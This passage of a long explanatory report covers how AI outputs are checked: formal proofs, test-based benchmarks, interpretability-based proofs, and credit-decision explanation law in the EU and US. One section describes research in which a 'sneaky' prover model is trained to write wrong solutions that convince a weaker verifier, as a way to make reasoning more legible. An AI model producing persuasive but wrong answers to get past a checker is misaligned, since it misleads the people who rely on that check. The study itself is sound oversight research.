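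Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. These failures don't affect whether a theorem with a Lean proof is true, but they matter a good deal for the other results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are right, and that reviewers accept 95% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. They will publish 95 right proofs and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the published proofs will be wrong. If 500 of the proofs had been right, the same reviewers would have published 475 right proofs and 25 wrong ones, and 5% would have been wrong. Readers can't tell which situation they are in without knowing how often the model fails.

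A Lean proof also does not show how the result was produced. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

Some of the results have been neither fully checked nor clearly explained. The release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had simplified his own work, but he doubts whether anyone understands the proof, and 72news.ru notes that nobody has finished checking it. Later in October, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has withheld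 the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other experts can't check the proof until it is public.

Reading a proof can reveal things that a check is not designed to find. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report from December, describes an OpenAI proof about the limits of computer circuits. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that the proof settles a harder problem than the one the model was given.

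### Tests for code

Programmers usually check their code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. They rarely prove it correct. The tests cover only those inputs, and a test may itself be wrong.

Suppose a program must split a number into two factors greater than 1. A test that accepts only "101, 103" for 10,403 is too strict. It makes programs look worse than they are by failing those that return "103, 101", although either order is correct. A test that checks only whether the two outputs multiply to 10,403 is too lenient and makes programs look better than they are, because it passes those that wrongly return 1 and 10,403.

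SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which AI systems fix real faults in open-source software. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the problems OpenAI did not audit, because it chose ones that models often failed.

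The audit also found that the leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could have remembered solutions instead of working them out. Because the two errors push scores in opposite directions by unpredictable amounts, a model's score no longer shows clearly how well it can program. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

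### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Many answers come with no formal proof or tests, only written reasoning that somebody has to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make that reasoning easier to judge, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the *prover*, earned rewards for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so that the verifier learned to catch increasingly subtle errors.

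As training progressed, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. This happened even though the helpful prover had learned to convince a small model, not people. The helpful prover became more accurate during training, but it remained less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. That model's solutions were harder to check, which resembles what Zhu and colleagues found after preference training.

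This training depends on knowing the right answers, because otherwise the researchers could not have told a helpful solution from a sneaky one. Its success on school arithmetic is therefore only indirect evidence that a weak checker could judge solutions to unsolved problems.

### Outputs with no ready check

An automated fact-checker often returns just a label, such as "false", so readers can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose that such systems also supply a *warrant*, which others can check separately from the verdict. It might record which document determined the verdict and what would have changed it. A logical derivation that a second program can replay counts as a warrant, but an attention map, which shows how a model weighted the words it read, does not. Even with a valid derivation, the verdict can be wrong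 if the document is false.

A prognosis is harder still to check, because no document can settle it yet. Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, suggest an indirect check. Suppose a model predicts a mental illness from a brain scan. Nobody can check this immediately, but the model could also use the scan to predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. If these predictions are right, they argue, the doctor has more reason to trust the prediction about the illness. They accept that the model could be wrong about everything, but consider this very unlikely if the predictions are somewhat independent of each other.

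However, the doctor can learn about the hard prediction from the easy ones only if they tend to go wrong together. Suppose instead that each of the three predictions is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then wrong in only one case in 1,000. But when the age and sex are right, the prediction about the illness is still wrong 10% of the time, as often as without the check.

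That could happen if some scans are blurred. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are blurred and the model can only guess on these, so it is wrong about sex half the time and about illness half the time. On the other 950, it is wrong about sex in 2% of cases and about illness in 6%, and the two errors are unrelated.

| Prediction of the patient's sex | Scans | Wrong about the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 956 | 7.2% |
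| Wrong | 44 | 31% |
| All scans | 1,000 | 8.2% |

A right answer about the patient's sex barely improves the doctor's confidence, but a wrong one would lead her to look at the scan again and probably notice the blur. The check would not catch errors with other causes. For example, if a patient's illness differs from those in the training data, a sharp scan will still show the patient's age and sex clearly, but the model may be wrong about the illness.

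Patil and Heinrichs also suggest adding suspected sources of bias, such as sex, to the predictions that a doctor can check. This can work against its purpose, because a model that can predict a patient's sex can also use it to predict the illness. For unwanted influences, they propose the opposite test, in which the model should predict them no better than chance.

They present a concept without testing it in an experiment, and acknowledge that it is hard to know which extra predictions suit which task. Badly chosen ones could make the check a gimmick or reduce the model's accuracy on the main task. They suggest feeding all the predictions into a second model that estimates how far to trust the main one. Developers would have to train the second model on records of past patients whose diagnoses are known, and could also use those records to measure how often the main model was wrong about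 the illness when it was right about age and sex.

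## What understanding a model adds to testing it

Testing a model on past cases can show how often it is wrong, even if nobody understands how it works. Some researchers conclude that users need well-tested models and can do without explanations. The main objection is that the test data may contain the same misleading cue as the training data, in which case only somebody who looks at how the model works will notice the problem.

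### The case for relying on tests

Afroogh and colleagues argue that users of an opaque model need evidence that it performs well, not an account of how it works. They compare this with medicine. Doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although scientists still do not fully understand how. Patients cannot judge the pharmacology, but they take it because they trust their doctors and pharmacists.

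For AI, Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to set standard tests, review the results and keep records of how accurate the predictions are in different settings. Users would then rely on the experts. The proposal leaves room for research into how models work as a tool for developers, but Afroogh and colleagues reject using post-hoc explanations to justify decisions to users.

They support this with a logical argument. Many post-hoc explanations, such as LIME's, use a second, simpler model to describe the original. If the simpler model described the original completely and faithfully, the original would be understandable and would not need explaining. If it did not, people would need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. But the argument assumes that an incomplete explanation is useless until something completes it. The attribution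 map that traced a "horse" score to the corner of a photograph left out nearly everything about the classifier, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues still learned from it what to cut out of the picture.

The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks. A clinical trial usually assigns patients to a drug at random, so those who take it do not differ systematically from those who don't. A model's test set is usually a collection of old records, which may contain the same correlations as the training data. A randomised trial of the model in use would be closer to a drug trial. Such a trial could have exposed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, but only after doctors had sent some asthmatics home. In the 1990s, researchers found the mistake without putting anyone at risk, by reading a rule.

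### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a model makes no errors on *n* independent test cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 1,000 cases, *p* is 0.299%. This gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. The limit is close to 3/*n*, so it takes about three million cases without an error to show that the rate is below one in a million. A single error among the 1,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.47%.

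The limit depends on the number of independent cases, which may be much smaller than the number of files.

| Cases without an error | Independent cases | Limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One scan from each of 1,000 patients | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Ten scans from each of 100 patients, if a patient's scans all succeed or fail together | 100 | 3% |
| The 20 patients in the test who have a rare condition | 20 | 14% |

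The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will meet in use. Suppose a classifier reads only the marker on an X-ray, as in the earlier example, and the marker matches the disease in 99.9% of one hospital's images. The classifier has a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 random images from that hospital right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37). If it does, the limit of 0.3% is correct for that hospital, where the true error rate is 0.1%. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the disease and half the patients are ill, the classifier would be wrong half the time. Testing another million images from the first hospital would measure the error rate there more precisely, but it wouldn't help estimate the error rate at the second.

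### Knowing what to test

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) group images by class and by whether the cue is present, then average the groups' accuracies to measure accuracy more reliably on data with a spurious correlation. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 X-rays in which the marker matches the disease 95% of the time.

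| Group | Images | Correct if the classifier reads only the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with marker | 475 | 475 |
| Ill, without marker | 25 | 0 |
| Healthy, without marker | 475 | 475 |
| Healthy, with marker | 25 | 0 |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 95%, but its average accuracy over the four groups is 50%. Running this test requires no explanation of the classifier, but somebody has to think of sorting the images by marker rather than by sharpness, the patient's position or some other feature. An explanation can suggest which cue to try, and the test can then show whether the classifier relies on it.

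One of Afroogh and colleagues' own examples, about models for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), illustrates this. The explanations led doctors to rely too much on the models, which turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. They rightly count this as a failure of explanation, but the eventual discovery was also about what the models relied on.

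Cynthia Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, but in a 2019 paper that Afroogh and colleagues cite, she argues for a different remedy, which is to use interpretable models. In one of her examples, an explanation method gave almost identical explanations for labeling the same picture of a dog "husky" and "flute", so neither could show why "husky" was the better answer. People can read an interpretable model's computation directly, so they don't have to wonder whether an explanation is faithful. Using such a model sacrifices little where it is accurate enough, as Caruana and colleagues' was for pneumonia, but for many image and language tasks, no interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the best neural networks.

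### How well explanations expose shortcuts

Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting image classifiers that have learned a shortcut. They deliberately made the conditions difficult, with few images and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and the validation data. In one task, the classifier had to tell smiling faces from others, and a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling ones. The attribution maps often highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces they hardly highlighted the mouth.

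A few such maps can mislead, because the maps look sensible for any picture that lacks the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore also used SpRAy, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used to group their maps. Each group should correspond to one way the classifier reaches its answers. A person then examines the groups and decides which reflect a shortcut.

SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images went against the correlation. This is a serious limitation because a model is most likely to learn a shortcut when there are few exceptions to it. Having few exceptions also made it hard to choose between corrected models. If a validation set contains only four healthy patients with a marker, one image changes that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

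Three of the five correction methods in the comparison use explanations, and these generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which works as follows for the smiling faces:

1. Software alters a picture slightly, while keeping it realistic, until the classifier changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. An expert looks at the altered picture. If the person is now smiling, the classifier responded to the right feature. If only the watermark has become bolder, it responded to the shortcut.
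3. The developers add the pictures of the second kind to the training data with the correct label, "not smiling", and train the classifier again.

The added pictures are the exceptions that the original data lacked. The share of altered pictures on which the expert agrees with the classifier's new answer is also a useful measure. It can be low even when test accuracy is excellent, and testers can calculate it without first identifying the shortcut.

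Deep feature reweighting, one of the two methods that don't use explanations, retrains the last layer of the network on equal numbers of images from each group. In the X-ray example, the smallest groups have 25 images each, so it could use only 100 of the 1,000 images. It also needs a group label for each image, as does every method in the comparison except counterfactual knowledge distillation.

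These results support using explanations to repair models, but they are weaker evidence that explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. Delzer and Bender knew which cue was misleading in each dataset, so they could recognise it in a map or a group of maps. Large experiments of this kind can also replace the human expert with a model that already uses the right feature, and a person may be less reliable than that model. Bender was the lead author of the work that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

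Explanations can raise false alarms too. Afroogh and colleagues discuss *suppressor variables*, which a model needs although they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a blood test gives a reading *r* = *s* + *b*, where *s* is the level of a substance that indicates disease and *b* is background noise, and a second instrument measures *b* alone. The best model computes *r* − *b*, which recovers *s* exactly. An attribution method will correctly show that *b* affects the output. A developer who knows that *b* is unrelated to the disease might take it for a shortcut and remove it, which would make the model worse.

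Engineers can also use an interpretable model to monitor an opaque one in operation. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of service every quarter of a second. A decision tree infers which service a user has from figures on the user's traffic. If the inferred service differs from the actual one, the system may be treating the user as a customer of another service. The tree was right for 82% of records with one version of the system and 91% with another, so a mismatch may well be the tree's mistake. Soundrarajan and colleagues call this verification, but it is a quick empirical check that proves nothing about the system.

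### Turning an explanation into a proof

Understanding a model can also make it possible to prove claims about its accuracy. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a trained network's learned procedure from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

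Their procedure is simple. A transformer uses weights called *attention* to combine information from different places in its input. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the sequence 10, 50, 51, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 51 and nearly all the rest to 50. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention, so 51 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

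The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues looked for *compact* proofs, which need less computation. Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of this type of transformer, and the result of that calculation for a particular model.

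One proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so a model that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on a more varied one. For 20, 35, 60, 10, the simpler sequences keep the largest number and the last one, and repeat one of the other numbers in the remaining places, as in 20, 20, 60, 10 and 35, 35, 60, 10. This leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of numbers to consider. The explanation also implies that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the least favourable order without weakening its result much.

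Proofs can be made even shorter by bounding different parts of the model separately. As with the interval method for ReLU networks, this can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of *y* and 1 − *y* + *z*, where *y* runs from 0 to 10 and *z* is 0 or 1. The lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −9, so the separate bounds add up to −9, although the sum is never below 1. Somebody who knows that the second part depends mainly on *y* can get a tighter bound by moving its average over *z*, which is 1.5 − *y*, into the first part. The first part is then always 1.5 and the rest of the second is at least −0.5, so the bounds add up to 1, the true minimum. Gross and colleagues used this trick where their explanation showed that a part of the model varied mainly with one number.

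| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Proven accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify one more part, with a careful bound on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
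| The same, with a cruder bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs shorter than the second give much lower bounds. So understanding a model does not make proofs both shorter and tighter without limit, but it can improve the bound at a given length. In all the models, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" was several hundred times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the main table of attention weights. In models where it was more dominant, the simple explanation left less out, and proofs of the same type and length gave higher bounds.

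This makes such proofs a way to grade explanations, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends because a tighter bound reflects a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof reflects a simpler one. A poor explanation leads to a guarantee that is true but useless, like the 0.0003% in the table, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Afroogh and colleagues argue on logical grounds that an incomplete explanation itself needs explaining, but here the incompleteness can be measured by how much it weakens the guarantee.

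The proofs cover accuracy as well as robustness because the correct answer has an exact definition. There is no such definition of pneumonia on an X-ray, so an equally good explanation of an X-ray classifier would not let anyone prove that its diagnoses are right.

### Why compact proofs are hard to scale

Worst-case assumptions weaken proofs much more in larger models. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors of 0.01 each. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with tiny transformers. They could approximate the main table of attention weights as a whole with little error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that produce the table, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude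 larger than the actual error, and the proof established practically nothing.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability research would not solve the problem, and they suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of strict proofs. Their transformers also have only one layer and lack some standard components of language models. Even in these simple models, they could not find a much shorter way to handle the copying step than multiplying out the matrices in full.

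### Circuits that provably match the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often try to find a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values, such as zero, and checking that the output stays nearly the same on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require this for every input in a region *Z*:

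for every *z* in *Z*: ‖*f*_C(*z*) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ*

Here *f*_G is the whole network, *f*_C is the circuit with the rest of the network held fixed, and *δ* is the largest difference allowed. The region consists of all small changes to a chosen set of images. To prove the condition, Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then run the verifier α,β-CROWN on it. Their basic procedure starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

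They compared the resulting circuits with circuits that the same procedure found by testing sample inputs.

| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Average time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
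| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet images | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits met the condition, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits agreed with the network on the inputs the researchers tried but differed too much from it on some nearby inputs. But sampling took less than a second per circuit, and the proofs are possible only for networks that a verifier can handle.

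The formula compares the circuit with the network, not with the correct answers. If the network mistakes a lorry for a car, a circuit that meets the condition will produce nearly the same scores and usually the same mistake. A proven circuit can still help people find mistakes if they can tell what its parts respond to, because the proof shows that the rest of the network makes little difference in that region.

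Even perfect agreement does not single out one explanation. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, a network takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and always outputs the second, *x*₂. One of its components passes on *x*₂, two pass on *x*₁, and two compute "*x*₁ or *x*₂, but not both". The contributions of the last four cancel. A circuit that contains only the first component matches the network on every input. A circuit with one component of each of the other two types also matches it, because it mixes *x*₁ into the answer and then removes it again. Neither circuit works without all of its parts. Someone who saw only one circuit would conclude either that *x*₁ plays no role in the computation or that it is essential, depending on which circuit they saw.

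### Inputs that provably fix the prediction

Verifiers can also produce explanations in terms of the input, which Hadad and colleagues mention as *formal explainable AI*. A typical formal explanation of an output is a set *S* of input features with this property:

for every allowed *z* that has the same values as *x* in *S*: class(*z*) = class(*x*)

If the features in *S* keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the other features vary within the allowed range. To find a small set, a program can start with all the features in *S* and remove them one by one, using a verifier to check after each removal whether the guarantee still holds.

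Suppose a loan applicant has a recorded income of 15 and a recorded debt of 3. The lender scores applicants by subtracting debt from income, and approves scores of at least 20. Debt cannot be negative, so her score can never exceed 15, and her income alone guarantees the refusal. She learns more from this proof than from a Shapley value, because it shows that no change in her recorded debt would get her the loan. But if a clerk swapped two digits and she really earns 51, her score should have been 48 and she should have been approved. The proof is still valid, because it covers only how the rule treats an income of 15, whatever she actually earns.

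A formal explanation can, however, prove that a model makes errors. Suppose a verifier proved that the pixels of a copyright tag are enough to fix the answer "horse", whatever the rest of the picture contains. The classifier would then label a photograph of a Ferrari with that tag as a horse, and we would know this without running the test. Its answer for the original picture would still be right if that picture contained a horse.

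## Legal duties to explain a decision, and what they leave open

The laws that entitle people to an explanation require one that a refused borrower can understand and use, not a mathematical proof. Four of these laws matter for someone like the loan applicant whose debt a clerk mistyped. The EU's GDPR covers the use of personal data, including decisions that software makes from it. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive sets rules for lending to consumers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

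| Law | Who has the right | What they can get | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based solely on automated processing | "Meaningful information about the logic involved"; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | How the system used their data, and the means to challenge the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | The reasons for the decision, and how much the system contributed |
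| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review | The reasons for the decision, and the means to challenge it |
| ECOA | Applicants whom a lender refuses | The specific, principal reasons | The reasons for the decision |

None of these laws entitles the applicant to the model itself, and none makes a decision lawful just because somebody has explained it.

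### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has now "arguably confirmed" this right.

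The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused her a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency claimed that the logic was a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough.

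The information she did receive seemed to be false. According to the court that later had to enforce the ruling, it showed that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. That court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency's explanation was true. The loan applicant whose letter gave a false reason would have needed the same check.

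The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. In this report's terms, the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of some other procedure does not meet the duty. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

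The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it may be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, notes that the suggestion about counterfactuals fits the facts of this case, in which a high score had apparently led to a refusal. He expects companies to use counterfactual explanations more widely.

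The duty to explain a decision can fall on a credit agency even when another company refuses the customer. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have replied that it only calculates scores, and the other company could have replied that it did not know how they were calculated.

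The CJEU did not decide whether CK was creditworthy or whether the phone company had to accept her. It said the right of access exists so that people can check that their data are correct and that companies process them lawfully. If they find a mistake, they need other rights to act on it, such as the right to have the data corrected.

### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, although Radtke sees no significant difference in their scope. Article 22 applies only if software alone makes the decision, while Article 86 also applies if, for example, a loan officer makes it on the basis of a system's output. The applicant can then ask what part the system played, which may matter a good deal if the officer approves whatever the system recommends.

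It is not clear when people can start to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this wording its date is still August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a company could argue that until December 2027 no system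 legally counts as high-risk and nobody can use Article 86.

Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke concludes that it adds little to the GDPR beyond explanations of the AI system's role. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation.

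EU countries must turn the directive into national law and apply that law from 20 November 2026, so a consumer relies on her own country's version of the right. Górski points out that this right is easier to invoke than the GDPR's because automated processing only has to be *involved* in the assessment. The lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

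Another paragraph of Article 18 requires lenders to assess borrowers using "relevant and accurate information" about their finances. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a debt of 30 when she actually owes 3, truthfully telling her the reason may satisfy the duty to explain, but the lender may still have broken the duty to use accurate information.

### The reasons a US lender must give

Under ECOA, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons, and a vague one, such as failing to reach a qualifying score, is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.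 But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

The commentary accepts more than one way to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose, with invented averages, that the lender in the loan example makes this comparison for the applicant with a recorded income of 45 and debt of 30.

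| Compared with | Their average income | Their average debt | Points she loses on income | Points she loses on debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | 25 | 15 | 5 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 40 | 20 | None | 10 | Debt |

Both notices would be true and lawful, and neither would have to state the debt figure in her file. She may question a notice that cites debt, since she owes so little, but she has less reason to check the debt figure if the notice cites income.

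Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps if the error came from a credit agency. The lender must then name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute mistakes in it. The Act would not help if the lender's own clerk had mistyped the debt.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that lenders cannot excuse missing reasons by saying their model is too complex to understand. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if the real one is not listed. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty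 to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the two circulars remain in force.

ECOA's duty to explain a decision is also separate from its other duties. A lender that refused a woman credit because of her sex, and wrote this on the notice, would have given the true and specific reason but also admitted to illegal discrimination.

### An accurate price that became unlawful

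Insurers in the EU used to openly charge men and women different premiums. In an invented example, a car insurer pays an average of 600 a year in claims for each young man and 400 for each young woman, and sets their premiums at the same amounts. Anyone can understand these prices, and they match the average cost of each group.

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment prohibited such differences in principle but let member states make an exception where sex was a determining factor in the risk, the difference was proportionate, and the figures were relevant and accurate. States that used the exception also had to ensure the data were published and kept up to date. An insurer could therefore meet demanding standards of openness and accuracy.

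In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09), brought by a Belgian consumer association, the CJEU struck down the exception in March 2011 without finding that the statistics were wrong. The directive aimed for equal premiums and treated men and women as being in comparable situations for that purpose. The court held that an exception with no end date worked against this aim and was incompatible with the right to equal treatment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

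From 21 December 2012, when the judgment took effect, an insurer could no longer lawfully sell a new policy at the lower price for women, although neither the explanation nor the statistics had changed. If the invented insurer has equal numbers of young men and women, it can cover the same claims by charging everyone 500. This price is lawful but less accurate, since it is 100 too low for the average man and 100 too high for the average woman.

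The ruling depended on the directive's aim and on the lack of a time limit, so it does not prohibit every price based on group statistics. But it shows that the law can forbid a company to use a factor even if that factor is disclosed, understood and predictive.

### A lawful decision with a poor explanation

The Apple Card is an example of the opposite. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples made similar complaints, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

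The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its report in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. The bank could explain the decisions people had complained about by citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. A lender may consider each person's own credit history, although many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. The report nevertheless criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had undermined customers' trust.

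A better explanation might have prevented many of the complaints, but it would not have shown whether there was discrimination. Suppose a bank truthfully tells every woman it refuses that her credit history is too short. Somebody would still have to compare many applications, as the department did, to find out whether the bank treats women worse than comparable men.

US law also does not entitle every dissatisfied customer to reasons. ECOA requires a lender to give them only when it refuses credit or offers less than the applicant asked for. If someone applies for a card without requesting a particular limit and accepts the low one she is offered, the lender generally does not owe her reasons.

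### Justification instead of explanation

Górski argues that credit law should require lenders to justify a decision with the reasons that support it, not to give a technical explanation of how they reached it. People expect the same of a judge, who should set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the result, but need not describe what went on in her brain or mind. In his view, sending borrowers the raw output of explanation software formally satisfies the law but gives them nothing to act on, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

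In the loan example, a technical explanation might tell the applicant that income contributed −5 to her score and debt −10. A justification might read: "Our records show that you owe 30,000. We lend only if your income exceeds your debts by at least 20,000, and yours exceeds them by only 15,000." The justification includes the false debt figure, so she can dispute it, and the lending policy, which she could challenge as unreasonable.

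Górski also criticises courts that have accepted general explanations. In 2023, for example, the Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors it used. Those weights may not explain an individual decision, since a model may give income half the weight in general while an applicant fails because of her credit history. Accepting general explanations is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's later judgment in CK's case, which concerns how a company used one person's data to reach a specific result.

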